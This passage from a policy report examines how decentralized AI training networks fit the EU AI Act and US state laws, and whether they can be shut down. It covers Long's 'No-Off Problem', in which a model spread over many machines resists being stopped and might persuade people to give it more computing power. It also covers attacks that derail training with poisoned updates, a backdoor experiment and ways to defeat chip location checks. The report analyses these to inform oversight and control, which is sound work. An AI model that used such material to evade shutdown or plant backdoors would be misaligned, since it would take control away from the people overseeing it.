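The duty to protect against theft would be especially hard to meet in an open network. It covers the model and its physical infrastructure, but in a network like Covenant AI's, every peer downloads the weights and owns the machine that holds them. The coordinator could argue that theft is not a risk because it plans to publish the weights anyway. That argument would be weaker during training, before anyone had tested whether the model was safe to publish.

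The provider would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold. The guidelines assume that developers plan their computing power before they start. The coordinator of an open network can't know in advance how many peers will join, so it would have to keep revising the estimate during the run. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Gauntlet's 2025 experiment, with its twofold uncertainty, would not have met this standard.

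It is also unclear which operations count. The guidelines include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 practice samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Open networks also discard work, and Covenant-72B's training run discarded nearly a third of the updates that peers submitted. If all submitting peers did the same amount of work, the total computation would be 24.4 / 16.9 ≈ 1.44 times the computation behind the accepted updates. A network whose accepted updates took 7 × 10^24 FLOP would then reach 10^25 if rejected updates counted. The guidelines do not address rejected updates, and some of these may have taken little work because the peer copied them.

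A provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A decentralized network whose training compute is just above 10^25 FLOP would have a fairly good argument, since it loses some of that compute to inefficiency and the leading companies already use far more. But the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and a network with no coordinator would have nobody to submit it.

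Above 10^26 operations, the state laws would also apply. Who is covered under these laws depends on who trained the model or initiated its training, so participants' positions differ somewhat from those under EU law. No court has interpreted the wording, so every answer in this table is an interpretation of the text.

| Participant | Did it train the model or initiate the training? | Main uncertainty |
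|---|---|---|
| Coordinating company | Very likely, since it planned and launched the run | In California, whether it "used" computing power that others owned |
| Validator | Possibly, since it decides which updates enter the model | Whether selecting updates is a form of training |
| Hardware owner | It trained part of the model but used far less than 10^26 operations | Whether peers acting together count as one person |
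| Token holder | Probably not by holding tokens alone | Whether voting to start or fund a run initiates it |
| Host of the weights | No | Little, unless it also trains the model |

The coordinating company might still avoid the heavier duties for large developers. This much computing time would cost about $520 million at the prices Sastry and colleagues assumed, so a company buying it would normally need large revenue or substantial outside investment. A network can instead pay participants in newly created tokens, which may never appear in the coordinator's accounts.

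Bittensor, for example, currently creates about 1.3 million TAO a year. Those tokens would be worth $500 million only if TAO averaged about $380, and one subnet receives only part of them. It is also unclear whether newly created tokens count as revenue. The coordinator could therefore oversee one of the most expensive training runs a network has ever attempted and still count as a small developer.

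In California, it would not have to publish a safety framework or face SB 53's civil penalties, because both apply only to large developers. Illinois will go further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only large developers will need the audit, and the requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A revenue test is a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but it works poorly when a company can use a great deal of computing power without earning the money to pay for it.

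### How judges have treated organizations without a company

Covenant AI is an identifiable company, but a future network might have no such company, or its founders might hand control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that manages software and shared funds through votes by token holders. Courts have not decided an AI case of this kind, but federal judges in California have issued two decisions about DAOs in finance.

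*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* concerned software for leveraged cryptocurrency trading. A company ran the software until 2021, when its two founders transferred control to a DAO's token holders. One founder had told members that the transfer would leave the team unable to comply when regulators asked it to. In September 2022, the Commission, a US financial regulator, settled with the founders and the company and sued the DAO.

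The DAO had no address, so the regulator delivered the lawsuit through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick later ordered the regulator to serve the two founders as token holders as well. In December 2022 he held that the service was valid and that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Under California law, a group can qualify as one if its members share a purpose and act under a common name, and fairness requires treating them as an entity. In June 2023 the court found that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

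The decision has limited weight because nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. Cryptocurrency groups and investors filed arguments about whether the DAO had been properly served, but the court ultimately entered a default judgment, largely accepting the plaintiff's account of the facts. The court also imposed the penalty on the DAO rather than on each person who had voted. The regulator had defined the DAO as the token holders who vote, and one of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this definition would punish people for taking part in governance.

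*Samuels v. Lido DAO* brought individual participants closer to liability. Lido lets people pool their cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money and sued, claiming the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido DAO was a general partnership. California law can treat people as partners if they run a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to form a partnership. Partners are generally liable for the partnership's debts.

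Samuels had also sued four investment firms that held Lido tokens. The judge let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly continue because Samuels had alleged that they took a meaningful part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged too little about its role. This early ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, so the judge had to assume that the allegations were true and did not find that any firm was a partner.

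An American court might apply these cases to a decentralized AI network. A subnet with a common name, a shared task and members who vote looks much like the association in *Ooki*. If it trained a frontier model, a court could treat the group as the "person" who did so, even though no single member used 10^26 operations. If courts followed *Lido*, investors who helped direct the project would be at more risk of liability than people who merely held its tokens.

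Hardware owners have a better defense than active investors. California's partnership law does not presume that people are partners just because they receive a share of the profits as payment for services, and a peer that earns tokens for computing looks more like a contractor than a co-owner. The defense would be weaker for a peer that also held a large stake and voted on how to run the network.

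Neither decision binds European courts, and neither concerned duties to test or document a product. A court would also need evidence that people still had some control. Members of both DAOs could vote to change how their service worked, whereas nobody could alter the core code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service. Current training networks are more like the DAOs, since people still choose the data, fix problems during training and decide what to release.

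### When a network only serves the model

When a network runs a finished model, the model's provider is usually known, because someone else built it. When Chutes offers Kimi K3, Moonshot is the provider under the AI Act, assuming Moonshot has not excluded the EU market. The other participants may still have duties, but mostly different ones.

The *gateway operator*, Chutes Global Corp., makes the model available but did not develop it or have it developed, so Chutes does not appear to be the model's provider. If a customer uploads its own model, the Commission's repository example suggests that the customer is the provider. Chutes would become a provider if it modified a model using more than a third of the model's original training compute and released the result.

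The *machine owner* fits the definition even less well. On Chutes, the owner does not choose the model, name it or offer it to the public. On a public mesh, the owner chooses which model to load, but loading a model that someone else has already released in Europe is not placing it on the market for the first time.

The *application developer*, who builds a product such as a medical chatbot on top of the model, may be the provider of an AI *system*, which the Act regulates separately from the model inside it. The guidelines also treat this developer as the provider of the model if they offer the system in the EU after the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. A small company could therefore take on a model provider's duties by choosing a model from a marketplace without reading its license.

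None of the three is a frontier developer under the state laws if it only runs or uses the model, even one trained with far more than 10^26 FLOP, because it has neither trained the model nor initiated its training.

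## Can a decentralized network be stopped, and should it be?

An order to stop a model works only if whoever receives it can carry it out. A company that trains on its own machines can turn them off, but in a decentralized network the coordinator controls some parts of the system and the contributors own the machines. Today's networks depend on a few small groups and companies, so someone could probably stop most of them during training. Some of their developers want to remove that dependence, which would make a dangerous model harder to shut down but also protect a useful one from a government or company that wanted to stop it.

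### The No-Off Problem

Long (2024) named this difficulty the "No-Off Problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. Protocol Learning is Long's term for training in which contributors receive part ownership of the model in proportion to the computing they supply. They would hold credentials that let them use the model or sell access to it. The network would spread the weights over many machines so that nobody could assemble a full copy for less than the cost of training a new model. Long considers this "unextractability" essential to paying contributors, because otherwise someone could copy the finished model and run it more cheaply in a data center, and the credentials would be worth little. The paper leaves the technical design to later work.

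Such a model would keep running as long as the machines still online held all of its parts. Stopping it would require the participants to withdraw at about the same time. Long expects the income to make them reluctant to do so, and it would also give newcomers a reason to replace anyone who left. A model that could influence people might also get them to supply it with more computing power, and Long notes that this would not require self-awareness.

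The difficulty depends heavily on how many copies of each part exist. If a model has n parts with r copies of each, and every machine has the same independent chance p of going offline, the chance that at least one copy of every part survives is

(1 − pʳ)ⁿ

Take an invented network of 200 machines, with 20 parts and 10 copies of each:

| Chance that each machine goes offline | Chance that the whole model survives |
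|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.02% |

Shutting down half the machines at random would almost certainly leave the model running, though more slowly. An authority that knew which ten machines held a particular part could disable the model by seizing those ten, or 5% of the network. It would have to act quickly, because one surviving copy or a backup on somebody's disk would be enough to restore the part.

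OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company has built for its own research. The system connects every research job in which a model produces output, including the practice answers that models write during training, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control system goes down, the models stop too. In a network like Petals, by contrast, the software replaces a lost machine with another and carries on. OpenAI's system covers only the company's research infrastructure, so it could not stop a stolen copy of the weights from running on someone else's computers.

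Long suggests a "model derailment attack" as an emergency measure against decentralized networks. Outsiders who thought a training run was dangerous could join it repeatedly and send harmful updates. If the network required deposits from contributors and checked their work only occasionally, the attackers would lose their deposits but might ruin the model. The attack would become less effective as networks got better at checking work, and Long concedes that physically disrupting the communication infrastructure might then be the only remaining option.

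Derailing a training run with harmful updates looks unreliable even against present networks. A validator like Covenant-72B's can reject the updates, and the team can restore an earlier saved version of the model, so attackers might only delay the training. They could not use this method against a model that had finished training.

### Would openness make up for the missing switch?

Long calls the No-Off Problem the core risk of Protocol Learning but argues that these networks would still lower the overall risk from AI. Leading companies keep their data and training methods secret, so users cannot know whether someone has planted harmful behavior in a model. In an open network, the design, the data and every change would be public, which Long says would remove this entire category of risk.

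That claim is too strong. A public recipe helps outsiders find poisoned data and question the developers' choices, but it does not reveal what each contributor's update did to the model. In a small experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, a participant with only part of a model planted a backdoor while the measured error barely changed. Public data also would not expose harmful behavior that emerged unintentionally from training. Unextractability would reduce openness, because independent researchers could query the model through the network but could not obtain the complete weights to examine.

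Long's argument about misuse also depends on nobody being able to extract the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. If the weights could not be extracted, changes would have to pass through the network's shared governance, and many people would have to agree to a dangerous one. This would be an advantage over publishing weights, but Covenant-72B does not have it, because every peer held a full copy during training and Covenant AI then released the model for anyone to modify. The advantage would also depend on the judgment of voters who earned money from the model's use.

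An unextractable model would be easier to eliminate than a published one in one respect, because it would be lost if enough machines went offline. Publishing a model's weights makes copying impossible to reverse, so the model survives the end of the network that trained it. However, unextractable weights give their owners a continuing income to defend.

Long also expects shared ownership to weaken the race between AI companies, because contributors would do better by pooling their machines than by competing. There is little sign of this so far. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis and Covenant AI have built rival systems, and Bittensor's subnets compete for the same supply of new tokens. Long works at Pluralis, which stands to gain if investors and regulators accept the argument.

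### Where Covenant-72B could have been stopped

The contributors to Covenant-72B could come and go freely, but the run still depended on several parties, any of which could have interrupted it.

| What the run needed | Who controlled it | Likely effect of withdrawing it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, data plan and learning rates | Covenant AI | No one to correct problems or finish the model | Another team with the same skills |
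| Choice of updates | The validator | The shared model stops improving | Another validator that the peers accept |
| Exchange of files | Cloudflare, through the peers' storage accounts | Peers cannot collect one another's updates | Another storage company, after changes to the software |
| Computing power | Peers with at least eight B200s each | Training slows, and stops if too few remain | New peers with equally expensive hardware |
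| Payment | Bittensor's blockchain | Most peers lose their reason to take part | Payment in another currency |

The validator was the most direct point of control. Lidin and colleagues explain that peers downloaded only the updates it selected. If it had announced no selection, the peers could have kept computing but would have had no agreed way to combine their work.

Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts, but each peer had its own, so the company would first have had to find out which of its many customers were taking part. Cloud companies could also have cut off any peer that rented servers from them. Losing a few peers would have mattered little, because the team kept spares.

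None of these interventions would have erased what the run had already produced. Each peer had the current weights, so a group that wanted to continue could have started again under a new validator. But the group would have needed people able to manage the run. Covenant AI's team knew when to adjust the learning rates, and hardware owners might not have. After Covenant AI published the weights, stopping the network would no longer have prevented people from using the model.

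### The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a few weeks after announcing the model. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls the network "is a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the company's control over its own discussion channels, abandoning its infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on it.

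Steeves denied these charges the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said that no one in his position can suspend payments to a subnet. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because they were not running, and that the sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a discussion channel, but said he did so because Dare was removing honest criticism.

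The two accounts of the payments differ less than they seem to. Under the rule then in force, anyone who sold a subnet's tokens, founder or not, reduced the subnet's future payments. So a large holder could put financial pressure on a training project without any special privilege. It is unclear how much Steeves's sales contributed.

Gaspar (2026) writes in *State of Bittensor* that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations, but Gaspar declares a financial interest in the Bittensor ecosystem. The Block points out that Steeves did not respond to the most important allegation, that he effectively controls the three-person group that approves changes to the network's software.

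Bittensor's own documentation, *Governance*, confirms that such a group exists and has great power. Software upgrades and other privileged operations go through three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind the network. There is no voting on the blockchain, and the developers have removed an earlier voting system. A government that wanted to change how Bittensor worked in mid-2026 would therefore have had three keyholders to pursue, although unwilling participants could have copied the software and started a separate chain. The documentation does not prove that Steeves controls the keyholders.

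Bittensor plans to dilute this power. Under its *Governance Plan* (2026), two of the three members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. Up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners would then have one or two days to review it. They could cancel it with 51% against, and otherwise it would take effect automatically. The three members could no longer act alone, but they could still reject any proposal. If a court ordered the three members to shut something down, the reviewers could block the change. Bittensor had not put this system into operation by mid-2026, and it would add no check on the three members until the reviewers take their seats.

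Dare's departure cost other people money. Gaspar reports that Covenant AI sold all its subnet tokens and that their prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours.

But Steeves rebuilt the subnet within four days under a new name, Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), an article on a site that promotes Bittensor. Teutonic's first model had 0.9 billion parameters, about an eightieth of Covenant-72B's size, although Steeves announced a goal of 1 trillion. Dare still held the subnet's owner key, and Steeves advised people not to buy the subnet's token until they had resolved the matter.

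Teutonic also drops the exchange of updates every 20 minutes. Instead, each contributor trains a complete model, by any method, to challenge the current best one, and validators compare the two on 10,000 samples. The best model earns all of the subnet's payments until another beats it. This design removes the shared storage and synchronized rounds, two of the points where someone could have interrupted Covenant-72B. It also requires each contender to have enough hardware to train the whole model, which would exclude nearly everyone at 1 trillion parameters. One company's departure thus ended Bittensor's most advanced training effort, at least for a time, but the system for paying contributors had a new use within days.

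### What happened when states acted against other networks

No government is known to have tried to shut down a decentralized AI network. Governments have acted against decentralized financial systems, and two cases show which parts they could reach.

Tornado Cash hides the origin of cryptocurrency by pooling deposits from many people and letting them withdraw the same amounts to new addresses. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. Its website went offline, the software host GitHub suspended its developers' accounts, and companies that connect users to the Ethereum blockchain blocked requests to it. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that deposits fell by about two-thirds in the following month.

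The core program kept running because it was code on Ethereum that nobody, including its developers, could change or remove. People could still use it without the website, and analysts traced funds stolen by North Korean hackers through it again in 2024. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the sanctions were unlawful as applied to this code. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the court held that a program nobody can own or control is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

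Authorities had more success against the developers than against the software. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and violating sanctions. Prosecution could therefore deter people from building or maintaining such a system even where it could not shut the system down.

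China's ban on Bitcoin mining targeted machines. In May 2021 the central government called for a crackdown, and over the next weeks provinces ordered mines to close. University of Cambridge researchers had estimated China's share of the world's mining power at 46% in April. By July the whole network had lost about half its computing power. A nationwide ban followed in September.

Bitcoin kept running after China banned mining in 2021. Transactions took longer for a few weeks, until the software automatically made mining easier. Many owners shipped their machines abroad, and the American share of mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. Total computing power was back near its old level by the end of the year. Some miners stayed in China and hid their operations. Cambridge estimates put China's share at zero in July and August, but above 20% again from September.

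An AI network would probably be easier to stop than Tornado Cash, whose program is so small that every computer on Ethereum can store and run it. A leading open model needs terabytes of memory and expensive chips, and somebody must keep paying for them. Training also needs people to make decisions for months. Prosecuting the managers of a run like Covenant-72B could end it without anyone seizing a machine.

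The mining ban is a closer parallel for the hardware. Owners of AI servers could also move them or rent servers in another country, and a training network could survive losing half its peers, as Bitcoin did. Training would slow, though new peers might later replace those lost. A ban in one country would therefore work best against a network that had most of its machines there and whose lost machines were hard to replace. Bitcoin's miners earned enough to justify moving, but AI networks have not yet shown that customers will pay enough to cover the cost of computing.

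### The case for networks that are hard to stop

The power to stop a model can also be misused, or used so broadly that it harms innocent people. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

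The government did not give Anthropic specific details of its concern. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that, as the company understood it, officials believed someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) examined it.

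The order affected more than Anthropic's own website. Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The same article quotes Dean Ball, a former White House official, who warned that people should expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. In a statement quoted in a press release, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic nonetheless supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments, under a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

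Long described the underlying problem in 2024. A few large countries host the companies that build the leading models, so their governments set the rules for users everywhere, most of whom never chose those governments. A hospital or school in another country could lose access to a model overnight because of a decision it had no part in and could not appeal. If several independent networks held the weights, they could keep serving the model.

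The same event also supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the officials were right and someone had found a serious way around the safeguards. Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours while it looked for a solution. On a network without an off switch, anyone who knew the method could have kept using it. The June order's secrecy and breadth seem the most objectionable things about it, and a better legal process would address both while preserving the ability to withdraw a dangerous model.

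Concerns about concentrated power go beyond government orders. Long argues that if most students learn from AI tutors built on a handful of models, a few companies will shape how those students see the world. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could help people and countries avoid losing economic and political influence to the owners of AI. Long also thinks smaller countries could contribute chips to a shared model and gain a say in its design without paying for a whole frontier project.

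Present networks give poorer participants much more access to the finished model than control over it. Dividing the machines among many owners does not by itself give those owners equal say in decisions. Anyone may download Covenant-72B, but contributing required eight of Nvidia's most expensive chips. Long acknowledges that owners of more computing power would have more influence in Protocol Learning too. On Bittensor, voting power comes from tokens, and three keys control the software.

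Access to private data may be the most distinctive benefit, because large companies could not easily match it by buying more chips. People and companies hold far more data than they publish, such as conversations, readings from cars and security camera recordings, and they hesitate to give it to AI developers. Kryś and colleagues point out that a network could let each owner train on its own data and send out only changes to the model. Hospitals in several countries, for example, could improve a shared model without sending patient records abroad.

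But privacy makes the work harder to check. A validator cannot run Gauntlet's test for copied updates on records it is not allowed to see. The updates may also reveal something about the records behind them. A private network might accept these limits if its members were known institutions bound by contracts, but a regulator could then easily contact and stop them. The benefit of using private data is therefore little reason to make a network anonymous or unstoppable.

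### Proliferation and the marginal-risk test

The main arguments against these networks are that they could spread dangerous capabilities and remove the remaining ways to shut a model down. Kryś and colleagues think the spread of capabilities would matter most if the companies that now publish strong models stopped doing so, since a network could then become one of the few sources of new ones. A network could also use reinforcement learning to keep improving the last strong open model.

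Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone the ability to use it on a large scale. That still takes specialized chips, usually in data centers, and a government that wants to shut a model down can approach the companies that run them. A true peer-to-peer network could remove this barrier by gathering enough scattered machines to serve many users with no company in between. The danger would be greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because an agent could do much more than answer questions if stopping it were delayed by hours.

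Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology, given available defenses. Kapoor and others proposed this test for open models in 2024. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad, but they conclude that governments may not need to intervene if networks stay well behind the frontier and society can develop adequate defenses.

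By this test, Covenant-72B adds very little risk, because much stronger models are free to download. A network that serves Kimi K3 adds somewhat more, because it makes a strong model easier to use without a powerful computer or an identity check. But many conventional companies also host open models, so someone refused by one can often go to another. The added risk would rise if those companies began to screen their customers carefully and the networks did not.

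A network that trained a model close to the frontier would be a different case, especially if nobody could withdraw the model. Testing before release would then matter more than it does for a company, which can correct a mistake by changing or removing its product. Covenant AI published intermediate versions as well as the finished model. This practice helps researchers, but it leaves no point at which someone could decide to keep a dangerous version private.

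The marginal-risk test has a weakness when the technology is hard to reverse, because it compares a network with the alternatives available today. People may build the payment system, recruit the machines and remove the last central controls (the three keys, the single validator and the coordinating company) while the models are still harmless. A much more capable model could later run on the same network, and by the time the network failed the test, those controls might be gone. This is a reason to judge a network's controls separately from its current model, and to be more cautious about removing the ability to stop it than about letting strangers contribute computing power.

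## Which rules and technical controls still reach these networks?

Low-communication training changes how developers connect their chips, but it does not reduce the number they need. At Covenant-72B's speed per peer, finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 22,000 B200s, whether they were in one building or spread across 2,700. Somebody would still have to manufacture, sell, power and pay for those chips, and a government can regulate each step.

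Rules about large buildings lose force when the chips spread out. Rules about individual chips, or about the people who run them, lose much less. In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level controls by how soon governments could use them. These are some of the ratings:

| Readiness | Controls |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls, cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection |
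| Possible soon with ordinary engineering | Chip registries, software-based location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips that count operations, remote off switches |
| Speculative | Built-in limits on data exchange between chips, training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

Ansari finds that the controls an international treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are among the least ready.

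### Export controls and chip registries

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules define restricted chips by their performance, and related controls cover the machines that make them.

A limit on each chip's performance matters less when buyers can combine many chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that performance per dollar matters most in that case. It calculates that Nvidia's advanced Hopper chips deliver about 70% of the training performance per dollar of the next generation, Blackwell. A buyer limited to Hoppers would therefore spend about 1.4 times as much on the same training run. Low-communication methods strengthen this argument because they let buyers combine chips at different sites.

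The controls have also loosened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a policy that allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to Chinese firms. Previously, the best chip they could legally buy was the H20, which by one estimate is one-sixth as powerful.

Export controls limit where a network can find contributors with suitable hardware. But owners in permitted countries can still pool their chips to train a model, and if the network publishes the weights, people in restricted countries can download them.

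These controls also depend on knowing where chips go after the first sale, but Ansari notes that they provide no way to find out. A registry would give each chip a unique identifier and record its owners from the factory to its destruction. Starting one for new chips is feasible because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips this advanced.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the owners and locations of random samples of chips and perhaps exempting people who own only a few. Whether a registry reached decentralized networks would depend on the size of that exemption. A threshold of up to eight chips would exempt every Covenant-72B peer that had only the minimum hardware. Including the gaming cards used for Pluralis-8B would mean registering a consumer product, which Sastry and colleagues advised against on privacy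 grounds.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures the total time t. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers per second, so the chip's distance d cannot exceed

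d = 300,000 × t / 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a signed reply after 4 milliseconds:

300,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 600 kilometers

No part of China is that close to Singapore, so the chip is not in China. If a smuggler had moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, the reply would have taken at least 25 milliseconds. In practice it would have taken 40 or more, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber and cables rarely run straight.

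An owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one may only mean that the connection is busy. The check also relies on the key staying secret. A smuggler who managed to extract it could leave a small device in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shanghai.

Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a system with several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could sign the replies.

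A location check could expose smuggled chips, including any in a secret training run, but legally bought chips in an open network would pass. The check does not reveal what a chip is computing or which other chips it works with.

### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose location signals, periodic audits at the buyer's site or another method, so the bill does not guarantee delay-based checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that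 an owner who can predict an audit can move the chips beforehand.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

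The Chip Security Act was still pending in early December 2026. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His support improves the chances of chip legislation in general but does not settle which bills will be in the final text.

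The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would pay people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission already does this for tips about financial fraud. The bill is not known to have become law.

Chips already sold are a problem for both bills. The Chip Security Act's wording seems to leave out a chip that has already reached its foreign owner, unless the owner transfers or re-exports it, and the act does not cover chips that stay in the United States. A software update could add location checks to some older chips, but an owner with something to hide would probably not install it. Replacing the hardware would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Epoch AI counted almost four times the computing capacity of those 4 million chips worldwide at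 the end of 2025. Rewards for tips could still help locate smuggled chips, because a person can report an old chip as easily as a new one.

### Meters and off switches inside chips

More ambitious designs would build the controls into the chip. Ansari describes one by the researcher Petrie that scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up

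10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Every block controls a piece of the chip's essential logic and has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. If an authority does not renew the allowance, the block stops and the chip fails. A design from the research organization RAND would instead slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed.

These switches could solve much of Long's No-Off Problem, because an authority could stop a network's machines without anyone's cooperation. But unless it knew which chips were taking part, it would have to shut down many innocent users too. A meter has a similar limitation, because it counts the operations of one chip, while the legal thresholds apply to a whole model. Somebody would have to add up the counts from many owners and establish that they belonged to the same run.

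The technology would also arrive late. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide adoption. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The largest decentralized runs could pass the European threshold years earlier, in 2027 or 2028, if their growth continues.

Security is another weakness, since contributors physically hold their chips. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Ansari replies that attackers cannot easily modify thousands of chips one by one, and that inspectors may only need to be able to detect tampering afterward. Governments that import chips may object even to a perfectly secure switch, because another country could use it against them.

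### Registering clusters by memory as well as speed

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues counts linked sites as one cluster, but inspectors who found one small site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger cluster. In April 2026 MIRI, the institute behind the draft, therefore added a second limit alongside the registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The new limit is 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

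The memory limit matters for older chips such as the A100, which has as much memory as a standard H100 but less than a third of its speed. The speed limit alone would allow an unregistered site about 50 A100s, together holding 4,000 gigabytes of memory, but the memory limit allows only 16 A100s. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the memory limit lowers the largest model a DiLoCo site could hold and train from about 250 billion parameters to 80 billion.

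MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. A developer could also get around the limit on model size by splitting the model between sites, as Pluralis does.

The two limits would cover some existing decentralized networks. A server with eight B200s is about as fast as 18 H100s, so every Covenant-72B peer would have had to register. A server holding Kimi K3's published files, which total 1.56 terabytes, would exceed the memory limit. But a server with eight H200s, which can run a compressed version of K3, would stay below both limits, as would the gaming computers that trained Pluralis-8B.

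### Finding unregistered clusters

Monitoring electricity use could help enforce a registration rule. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a site with 16 H100s uses about 16 kilowatts for its servers and another 10 for cooling, together as much as 20 American households use. Such a site also runs day and night, unlike most businesses. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load. Utilities have found hidden sites of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its grid with what its meters recorded, and cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%.

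A developer could hide the same site inside a business that already uses at least five times as much power. Meters would not reveal it directly, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that, in many scenarios, a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a hidden network would require about 30,000 inspections, roughly as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out each year. The analysis excludes sites that generate their own power. Looking for high electricity use would not help inspectors find gaming computers, since a machine with one RTX 4090 uses less electricity than an average household.

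### Cloud companies and network equipment

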